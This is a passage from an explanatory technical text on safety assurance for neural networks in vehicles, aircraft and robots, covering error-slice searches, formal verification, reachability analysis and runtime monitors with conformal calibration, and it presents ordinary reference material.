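Testing by slice requires labels for the conditions in each image, and most datasets include only a few. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automates the labelling with CLIP, a network that matches images to text. Engineers list attributes from the ODD, such as clothing colour, and CLIP labels each pedestrian with them. A search algorithm then looks for large groups, defined by one or two attributes, that have high error rates.

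CLIP makes mistakes, which blur the difference between groups. Let $e_C$ be the error rate among objects that CLIP labels with an attribute and $e_{\neg C}$ the rate among the rest. If CLIP is right about a share $\pi_C$ of the first group and $\pi_{\neg C}$ of the second, the error rate among objects that truly have the attribute is

$$e_S = \frac{\pi_{\neg C}\,e_C - (1-\pi_C)\,e_{\neg C}}{\pi_C + \pi_{\neg C} - 1}.$$

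For example, if the measured error rates in two groups are 30% and 5%, and CLIP sorted 80% and 95% of the images in them correctly, the corrected rate for the first group is 37%. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test, which is doubtful because blur and darkness can cause errors in both. In a test on portraits with known labels, a classifier failed to recognise 69% of women in hats as people. The uncorrected estimate of this rate was 38%, and the corrected estimate was 61%.

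Gannamaneni and colleagues then searched for weak slices in pedestrian detection, after excluding people who appeared very small in the images. A Faster R-CNN detector missed about 6% of the remaining pedestrians in BDD100K overall, but 22% in one slice that contained 14% of those pedestrians. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from European cities, another model missed 1.5% overall and 10% in its worst reported slice. Partial occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour recurred in the descriptions of both models' weak slices.

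This search can find only weaknesses that involve the listed attributes. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model propose conditions in words, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps the condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. The method produced 102 candidate slices, of which 74% matched weaknesses that experts had identified. An earlier method that combines simple tags produced 3,666, of which 36% matched.

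Testing each of the 3,666 candidate slices at the 5% level would flag about 183 by chance, even if none were a real weakness. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flagged slices that are false findings, and Zhang and colleagues report that their results remain stable under it. This standard is looser than dividing the allowed error rate among all slices, but it suits a search for weaknesses, where a false finding only wastes some effort. When developers approve slices for use, the stricter correction is appropriate because a false pass exposes people to a model that fails too often.

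Once developers know about a weak slice, they can exclude it or improve the model. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images of partly hidden bicycles, and its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining. Developers then have to measure the slice again on new images, because they picked it for its high error rate on the old ones, and part of that rate may have been due to chance.

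A search of this kind can find a model's weaknesses only in cases that the test data include. If a dataset has no road workers in reflective strips at night, the method can propose that slice but cannot test the model on it.

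## Proving that a region is safe

A test checks one input at a time, so a slice that passes thousands of tests can still contain an input on which the network fails. *Formal verification* covers every input in a region at once. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of permitted outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$f(x) \in \mathcal{Y} \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

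The verifier may find a proof, find a *counterexample* (an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output is not permitted), or run out of time. A proof has no confidence level, unlike the statistical boundaries that engineers estimate from tests. But it covers only the inputs in $\mathcal{X}$, so its value depends on whether $\mathcal{X}$ contains the inputs the system will encounter.

### Bounding a tiny network

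The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*, which works out the range of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. Take a network with two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output, a braking command that must stay below 1.5 m/s²:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as a ReLU, is common in neural networks. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above the limit, the method cannot prove that the output stays within the limit. No input produces an output of 2, because $h_1$ is positive only when $x_1$ is larger and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is larger, so the two hidden neurons cannot both equal 1. Interval bounds do not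 account for this connection between the neurons.

*Branch and bound* recovers it by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$, and if $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the proof is complete. If the limit had been 0.8, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$.

Each neuron that can be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases, and for 300 neurons that number has 91 digits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that a verifier that always reaches an answer needs exponential time in the worst case. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. A method called CROWN replaces each ReLU with straight lines. If the input $a$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u >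 0$, then

$$\max(0, a) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(a - l).$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $h_1 \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives $y \le 1$ without any splitting. In larger networks the straight-line bounds are loose, so the leading verifiers combine them with branch and bound and process thousands of cases in parallel.

### The certified radius

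For images, researchers usually ask how much an input can change before the network's decision does. The *certified robustness radius* of an input $x_0$ is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which a verifier has proved that the decision stays correct for every $x$ with

$$\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon.$$

In an image, this allows every pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently.

Suppose the car in the example brakes only when the network's output exceeds 0.6. When both readings are 0.5, the output is 0 and the car does not brake. If each reading can shift by $\varepsilon$, the output can reach $2\varepsilon$, so the car still does not brake for shifts up to 0.3. Interval bounds give an upper limit of $4\varepsilon$ on the output, so they certify a radius of only 0.15. A small certified radius can mean that the network is fragile or that the bounds are loose.

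*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the classification stays the same within a given radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports it for networks trained to be robust. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stay correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Training for larger changes thus lowered ordinary accuracy considerably, and all four figures are far below the 99.9% that one failure in 1,000 would require. Certified accuracy is also only an estimate from a sample, because the proofs cover the test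 images and small changes to them, but not the next image from the camera.

### ACAS Xu

Proofs are more useful when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers tried an early verifier, Reluplex, on it in 2017. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

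The researchers wrote ten properties. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. Early verifiers took between seconds and days per case and never finished some of them. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

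Each property covers a whole block of possible encounters, which no number of tests could do, but it concerns only a single advisory. To find out whether the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to follow what happens after that advisory.

### Following the system through time

A controller's output changes the state of the aircraft, and the new state determines the controller's next input. *Reachability analysis* bounds the states this loop can reach. Engineers start with a set of states, such as all positions within a metre of a runway's centreline. A verifier bounds the controller's outputs over that set, and a model of the physics then gives a set containing every possible next state. Repeating the calculation gives a set for each time step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period, provided the physical model is right.

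The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess can compound. Suppose an aircraft starts up to 1 metre from the centreline, and its controller corrects half of the offset at each step. After ten steps the true offset is at most a millimetre. A method that treats the offset and the correction as independent adds the correction's range, [−0.5, 0.5], to the offset's range, [−1, 1], and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed set grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends 58 metres to each side.

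Dividing the starting set into small cells limits the problem. With cells 10 centimetres wide, an aircraft between 0.9 and 1 metre from the line gets a correction between −0.5 and −0.45, so its next offset is between 0.4 and 0.55 metres. After four steps the occupied cells extend only 20 centimetres on each side of the line, and they stay there. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A hundred cells per variable means 10,000 cells for two variables and 10²⁴ for the 12 that describe a small drone. Other methods therefore track how the variables depend on each other.

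So far, this works only for small systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 test problems. One tool, CORA, proved that a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly slows. For a spacecraft docking over 40 seconds, simulations looked stable, but the computed set grew so fast that CORA could not reach a conclusion. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank each dimension of the starting set to 40% of its original size, which left about 2.6% of the original volume.

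Training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

The test problems include VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below and has to stay at least 100 feet above it for ten seconds. When the pilot responded with the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved that the aircraft stays far enough above the intruder for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst permitted response, only the slowest descent was safe. A violation is not in itself a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally.

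### A taxiing aircraft with a generated view

A camera adds another difficulty because reachability analysis requires knowing which images the controller could receive in each state. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically. To address this difficulty, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generative model in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

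Their controller steers a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. From a wing camera's image, a network estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$, and a simple rule sets the steering angle $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$. The physical model for a time step $\Delta t$ is

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi,$$

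where $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels.

Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It produces an image from $p$, $\theta$ and two extra numbers, which represent variations such as where the dashes of the centreline appear. They joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They then divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 (16,384) cells and used branch and bound to find the range of steering angles in each.

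The aim was to prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline, and move towards the centre. The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, many of which probably have no time to turn. From any offset up to 10 metres and any heading error up to 10 degrees, the computed set of possible states shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there.

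These results hold for the images the generator can produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how the researchers had reduced 200 × 360 pixel colour images to 8 × 16 pixel greyscale ones to make the analysis feasible. All the images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. The largest difference was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line, but the distances were not zero, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover most of the simulator's own images. Proving the controller safe for all images within a certain distance of a generated one would close this gap, but Katz and colleagues left that to future work.

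### How large a network verifiers can handle

In 2025 the National Academies judged verification "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. They noted that researchers compared verifiers on small image sets such as CIFAR-10, and called VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, a serious challenge.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the image problems.

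| Network and permitted change | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector, small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifiers trained to be robust, small pixel changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, pixel changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers, tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

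Contributors chose many of the questions for their difficulty, so these shares do not describe networks in general. Still, the verifier could not prove any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, even though they read between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16 but only 63% of those about the much smaller robust classifiers. Memory is one limit on the size of network that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39% on some wide networks by spreading the weights over two graphics processors, without changing the bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but it bounds the behaviour of individual attention layers, not the model's answers.

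Developers can also build a network whose output cannot change quickly. If the gap between its two highest scores is $m$ at a given input, and that gap changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, the decision stays the same for any input within a distance $m/L$ of the original. The method suits large networks because it requires no search. *LipNeXt* (2026), cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), scales it to billion-parameter models.

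The Academies' verdict is therefore out of date on parameter count alone, but it still holds for the perception models that cars and aircraft need. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that formal verification does not yet apply to large object detectors, and that researchers certified a runway detector only on image crops of 128 × 128 pixels. SMIRK's pedestrian detector is far smaller than VGG16, so its size alone would not rule out a proof. The greater obstacle is the lack of a specification, because a verifier would need a definition of the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

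A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The organisers counted 94 answers from the verifier NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a car's computer rounds its numbers. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

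### Rain, glare and new objects

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover small pixel changes, which do not describe what goes wrong on a road. If dusk halves the brightness of an image, a pixel with a value of 200 falls to 100. That is a change of 100/255, far outside a radius of 8/255. Most of the images within that radius contain noise that no camera would produce. The National Academies make the same point about weather, and consider pixel changes more relevant to malicious attacks.

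Researchers have responded by specifying realistic changes directly. A uniform change in brightness adds the same number $b$ to every pixel, so the verifier has to cover one range of values for $b$ instead of a separate range for each pixel, which makes large changes easier to handle. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) examines brightness and contrast in this way for a 657,000-parameter network that locates points on an aircraft. But dusk also adds sensor noise and changes the shadows, which a proof about uniform brightness doesn't cover.

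The same work uses a *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of a few chosen images, to model people and vehicles appearing near the aircraft. Averaging an empty scene with one that contains a person gives a half-transparent person. Averaging two images of a person in different places gives two faint people, not one person standing between them. Proofs over such a set therefore cover impossible scenes and leave out ordinary ones.

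Camera movement can be described exactly with geometry, at least in a room that researchers have scanned in detail. The competition's questions about indoor objects use this description, but only for tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Larger movements change more pixels, which makes the bounds too loose for a proof.

For weather, the National Academies suggest training a generative model to learn how weather changes images, then verifying the network on the images it generates, as in the taxiing example. The competition includes a similar problem, in which a generator slants handwritten digits. Six verifiers settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and eight violations. Slanting a digit is much simpler than adding rain to a street scene, and a rain generator would have to produce every pattern of drops and reflections that matters to the detector.

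Engineers can test that assumption. Suppose they prove a controller correct for every image within some distance of a generated one, and then find that all images from 3,000 new, independent encounters lie within that distance. They can be 95% confident that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 produces an image the proof doesn't cover, and therefore that the controller fails in fewer than one in 1,000. Testing the controller directly on those encounters could support the same claim. The proof is more useful when engineers retrain the controller, because they can verify the new version over the same set of images without collecting more encounters.

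A new kind of object is harder for a proof to cover than rain. If no deer appears in the images used to train the generator, the generator is unlikely to produce one, and a proof over its output will not cover a deer on the runway. Measuring the distance between the training images and the generated ones would not reveal the omission, because the deer is missing from both.

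## How monitors detect departure from the safe region

A *runtime monitor* checks during operation for inputs that the tests and proofs do not cover, such as the deer on the runway, and can reject the network's output. Ideally, it would reject every wrong output and no others. Real monitors rely on indirect signs of error, because a monitor that could always compute the right answer would make the network unnecessary.

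Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the signs they use:

- *ODD monitors* check whether the declared operating conditions hold.
- *OOD monitors* compare the input with the training data.
- *Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors* examine the network's internal values and its outputs.

Many researchers also use "OOD detection" for methods that read the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues count these as OMS monitors, because an unusual internal value can come from an unusual input or from an error in how the network processes an ordinary one.

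### Checking the declared conditions

An ODD monitor usually applies a list of rules. For the landing aid, a program takes the aircraft's position from a satellite receiver and its attitude from inertial sensors, converts them into the six numbers that define the approach cone, and compares each number with its permitted range. The original cone allows a yaw of at most 10 degrees, so if an aircraft approaches with a yaw of 12 degrees, the monitor rejects the network's output, even if the image is clear and the other five numbers are in range. A monitor for a pedestrian brake could check the vehicle's speed and the readings from a rain sensor and a light meter in the same way.

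Sensor errors reduce the usable range. If the yaw reading can be wrong by up to one degree, the monitor has to reject readings above 9 degrees to be sure the true yaw is within 10 degrees.

Such a short program is easy to verify, but it checks only conditions that someone has listed and a sensor measures. When Dario and colleagues added fog and noise to their test images, the recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the fog or noise, and it would not detect a deer either.

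### Comparing the input with the training data

Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor uses four properties of an image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. They calculate these for every training image, fit a probability distribution to each property, and mark off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor then calculates the same four properties for each new image and rejects the image if any value is extreme.

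Entropy measures how evenly an image uses the available grey levels. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels with grey level $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

An image that uses all 256 brightness levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. If fog reduces the same scene to 32 equally common levels, the entropy falls to 5 bits. A monitor with a lower limit of 5.5 bits would reject the foggy image. Checking more properties also adds false alarms. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they may reject up to 4%.

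A monitor that uses these statistics misses any change that leaves them within their usual ranges. In the landing experiment, the monitor rejected nearly every image with added noise. It rejected images with a moderate frosted-glass blur only about as often as clean ones, even though the blur nearly doubled the network's errors. A distant deer covers too few pixels to affect any of the four statistics.

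Detecting unfamiliar content requires a method that analyzes what the image shows. One option is an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress the training images and reconstruct them. It should reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. However, the autoencoder is a learned model too, and it may reconstruct an unfamiliar object, such as a deer, quite well. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor also doesn't account for how the network it protects would perform, so it rejects unfamiliar images that the network would have handled correctly.

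### Unusual values inside the network

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers at each layer. The numbers in the later layers, called *features*, reflect what the network has detected in the image. Monitors can compare these features with those of the training images.

For *Mahalanobis distance*, engineers run the training images through the network, record a feature vector $z$ for each, and calculate the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. For each new image, the monitor calculates

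$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

and rejects the image if the distance is above a threshold. Suppose there are two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean on an ordinary ruler. But their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because in the training images the two features almost always rise and fall together.

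Mahalanobis distance works best if the features form a single cluster. If a feature is near −5 in all daytime images and near 5 in all night-time ones, its mean is 0. An image with a value of 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, although it resembles no training image. *Nearest-neighbour distance*, the average distance to the $k$ closest training images, is about 5 for this image and would reveal the problem. To compute it, the monitor has to store the training features and search them for every new image.

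*Box abstraction* is simpler. Engineers sort the training features into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each cluster. The limits for each cluster form a box, and the monitor accepts a new image only if its features fall inside at least one box. For example, if a cluster contains the points (1, 2), (1.5, 3) and (2, 4), its box runs from 1 to 2 for one neuron and from 2 to 4 for the other. The monitor accepts (1.8, 2.1) and rejects (2.5, 3). The check is fast because it needs only a few comparisons per neuron.

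A single outlier can make a box too large. If the training data include a misclassified image at (9, 9), the box stretches to cover everything from (1, 2) to (9, 9). Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend building the box without the training images that the network misclassifies. In their tests, this raised the share of errors a box monitor detected from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no additional false alarms.

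### Confidence, disagreement and inconsistency

A classifier gives each class a raw score $z_i$ and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The *maximum softmax* monitor rejects an output if the highest probability is too low:

$$\max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The *energy score* uses the raw scores directly:

$$E = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Suppose a network scores "pedestrian" and "background" at 10 and 5 for one image, and at 2 and −3 for another. The scores differ by 5 for both images, so the maximum softmax probability is 99.3% for both, but the energies are −10.0 and −2.0. A monitor that rejects high energies can reject the second image, which gave the network little evidence for either class.

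*Ensembles* measure disagreement among several networks, which engineers train from different random starting points and run on each image. If five networks estimate a pedestrian's distance at 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 metres, the standard deviation is 0.7 metres. If they estimate 12, 28, 30, 45 and 50 metres, it is 15 metres, and the monitor rejects the estimate. Running five networks takes five times the computation of running one, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If none of them has seen a road worker in reflective strips, all five may agree that the road is empty. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, used five small networks to flag surprising robot movements and found no clear advantage over a simple linear model fitted to the same data.

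*Consistency monitors* compare successive outputs. A car that travels at 15 metres per second and processes ten frames per second gets 1.5 metres closer to a standing pedestrian in each frame. If the network reports the pedestrian at 20 metres, the next frame should show them at about 18.5 metres. The monitor raises an alarm if the pedestrian vanishes, jumps to 26 metres or is relabelled as a bicycle. In the Tempe crash, the software's label for the woman kept changing, which such a check could have flagged. But the monitor can't catch a network that misses the pedestrian in every frame, because those outputs are consistent.

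Like confidence scores, many OMS monitors, including Dario and colleagues' box monitor, cover only the objects that the detector reports, so they cannot flag an object that it misses. Failing to detect a runway on a landing approach is suspicious because one should be there, but a road often has no pedestrians, so detecting none is normal.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Most of these methods produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Engineers collect scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from encounters that the network handled correctly and did not use to build the monitor. For a new encounter with score $s$, the *conformal p-value* is

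$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one. The monitor raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$.

Suppose there are 19 calibration scores. If the new score is higher than all of them, $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. If two of them are at least as high, $p = 3/20 = 0.15$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the monitor raises an alarm only in the first case.

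The resulting guarantee is that the monitor raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$ on a new encounter of the same kind that the network also handles correctly. This requires the 20 scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so the new score has only a one in 20 chance of being the highest. The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the scores' distribution, and it holds even if the score is a poor sign of error.

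With $n$ calibration encounters, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm limit of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 encounters. The limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, about one set in seven gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for driving data. Neighbouring video frames are very alike, so engineers should calibrate on whole encounters or drives, using the highest score from each. *SAFE* (2025) takes a similar approach in a failure monitor for robot arms. The monitor's threshold varies over time, and the score of a new successful run should stay below it from start to finish with probability $1-\alpha$.

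Exchangeability also fails when conditions change. If a car's monitor was calibrated in summer and the car drives into snow, scores may rise even where the network still works, and false alarms will then exceed the limit. That is inconvenient but may be safe, whereas a change that lowers the scores of encounters in which the network fails is more dangerous.

### Accumulating evidence over a stream

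A limit of 1% per encounter still produces about ten false alarms in 1,000 encounters. A *conformal martingale* instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor ranks each new score among all the scores so far, including those from earlier in operation, which gives a stream of p-values $p_1, p_2, \dots$ It starts with $M_0 = 1$ and updates

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p_t}}.$$

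Low p-values increase $M$ and high ones reduce it:

| p-value | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 |

$M$ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. As long as the scores are exchangeable, it does not grow on average, because the average of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ over p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 is exactly 1. A gambler who starts with one pound in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 pounds. The general result, Ville's inequality, is

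$$P(M_t \ge C \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

If the monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%. A single p-value of 0.01 raises $M$ from 1 to only 5, but three in a row raise it to 125 and trigger the alarm. Six consecutive p-values of 0.04 also trigger it.

The method reacts slowly after a long normal period. Ordinary p-values typically shrink $M$ by about 18% per encounter, so after 100 encounters $M$ is a few billionths. It would then take 15 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to reach 100. Engineers can restart $M$ at 1 every day, but the 1% limit then applies to each day separately. Even after a restart, $M$ needs several unusual encounters to reach 100, so the method is better at detecting a dirty lens or a change of season than a deer on the runway.

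### Missed failures

Neither kind of bound limits how many failures the monitor misses, because both calculations use only the scores of encounters that went well. A monitor that ignores the camera and assigns random scores would meet a 5% false-alarm limit but detect only 5% of failures.

The limit also does not show how often an alarm is right. *SAFE* misleadingly states that when a score leaves the permitted band, "we can declare a failure with nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$. Suppose ten of 1,000 encounters are failures, and the monitor detects all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Only ten of its about 60 alarms, or 17%, are then real.

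Engineers need examples of failures to put a limit on how often a monitor misses them. If a monitor detects all 59 failures in a test, and those failures are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of failures, but only for failures like the ones tested. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on false alarms for a robot monitor called FIPER, and states that a similar result for failures would need failure data. Collecting such data can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

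In tests with a conformal band as its threshold, FIPER missed 28% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs, although the false-alarm limits were set between 1% and 10%. The excess is probably due to test runs in altered conditions that the calibration runs did not include. A more sensitive threshold, which the proof of the false-alarm limit does not cover, reduced the misses to 9% but raised the false alarms to 35%.

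### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

A monitor misses fewer failures when its score follows the network's errors more closely. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is based on the assumption that a network is usually right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues tested this assumption in 54 combinations of image classifiers and datasets. They simulated a perfect OOD monitor, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one, and counted how many of the misclassified images it rejected.

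The perfect monitor did best when the unfamiliar images showed classes missing from the training data, because the classifier is bound to be wrong on all of them. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, and every error it missed was on a familiar image. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of familiar ones, or contained deliberate attacks. In those tests it also rejected many correct outputs.

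In operation the share of missed errors could be much larger, because most inputs are familiar. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on all of them and on 2% of the 9,900 familiar ones. A perfect OOD monitor would detect 100 of the 298 errors and miss the other 198, or about two thirds.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. A box monitor detected the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who chooses a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images may therefore miss the one that detects the most errors.

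Later work on robots supports this. Römer and colleagues tested a monitor that measures how far camera features are from clusters of familiar ones, and it raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the features of a general-purpose image network, successful and failed runs of the same task lay close together. Distance in such features mostly reflects which task the robot is doing. When Liu and colleagues trained features on examples of success and failure, images from late in failed runs of different tasks moved closer together.

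### Predicting when a robot will fail

Many robots are now controlled by a *policy*, a learned model that turns camera images directly into movements. Some policies, called vision-language-action models, also take an instruction in words. There is often no single correct movement to compare a policy's output with, so researchers have built monitors that predict whether the whole task will fail.

FIPER combines an unfamiliarity score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about how to move. To score unfamiliarity, it trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed, using only observations from successful runs. The trained network's error is small on observations similar to those and larger on unfamiliar ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible movements from the policy and calculates their entropy. The entropy is high if the movements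 scatter in all directions, but low if half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, because the policy then has two clear options.

FIPER adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds. If one total were enough to raise an alarm, FIPER would detect practically every failure but also raise false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

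*SAFE* instead trains a small network on the policy's internal values, using both successful and failed runs. On simulated tasks outside its training data, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time. Nearest-neighbour distance achieved 74% at best and Mahalanobis distance 67%. Guessing would give 50%.

ReAP estimates the risk of a movement before the robot makes it. One network rates the risk in the current image. Another predicts how the image's features will change if the robot makes the proposed movement, and ReAP rates the prediction in the same way. It raises an alarm if either rating is too high. Liu and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. On a real robot, it was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. In simulation, the first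 alarm came on average 41% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, which splits a policy's internal values into features with meanings such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close". MIND tracks how long each feature stays active and how often it switches on and off, and raises an alarm when the pattern resembles earlier failures. In one failed run, the policy prepared to close the gripper, but no feature for a grasped or lifted object became active.

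| Monitor and test | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, five simulated and real tasks | 91% | 35% | On average 30% of the way through the maximum run time |
| MIND, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% | Median of 10 steps after the failure began |
| MIND, real robot putting a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 13% (one run) | Median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot |

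In the last row, a typical alarm came at about the moment the failure began, not two seconds before it, because the operator usually stopped the robot about two seconds after something went wrong. When the same robot stacked cups, MIND detected every failure on the second cup and none on the first.

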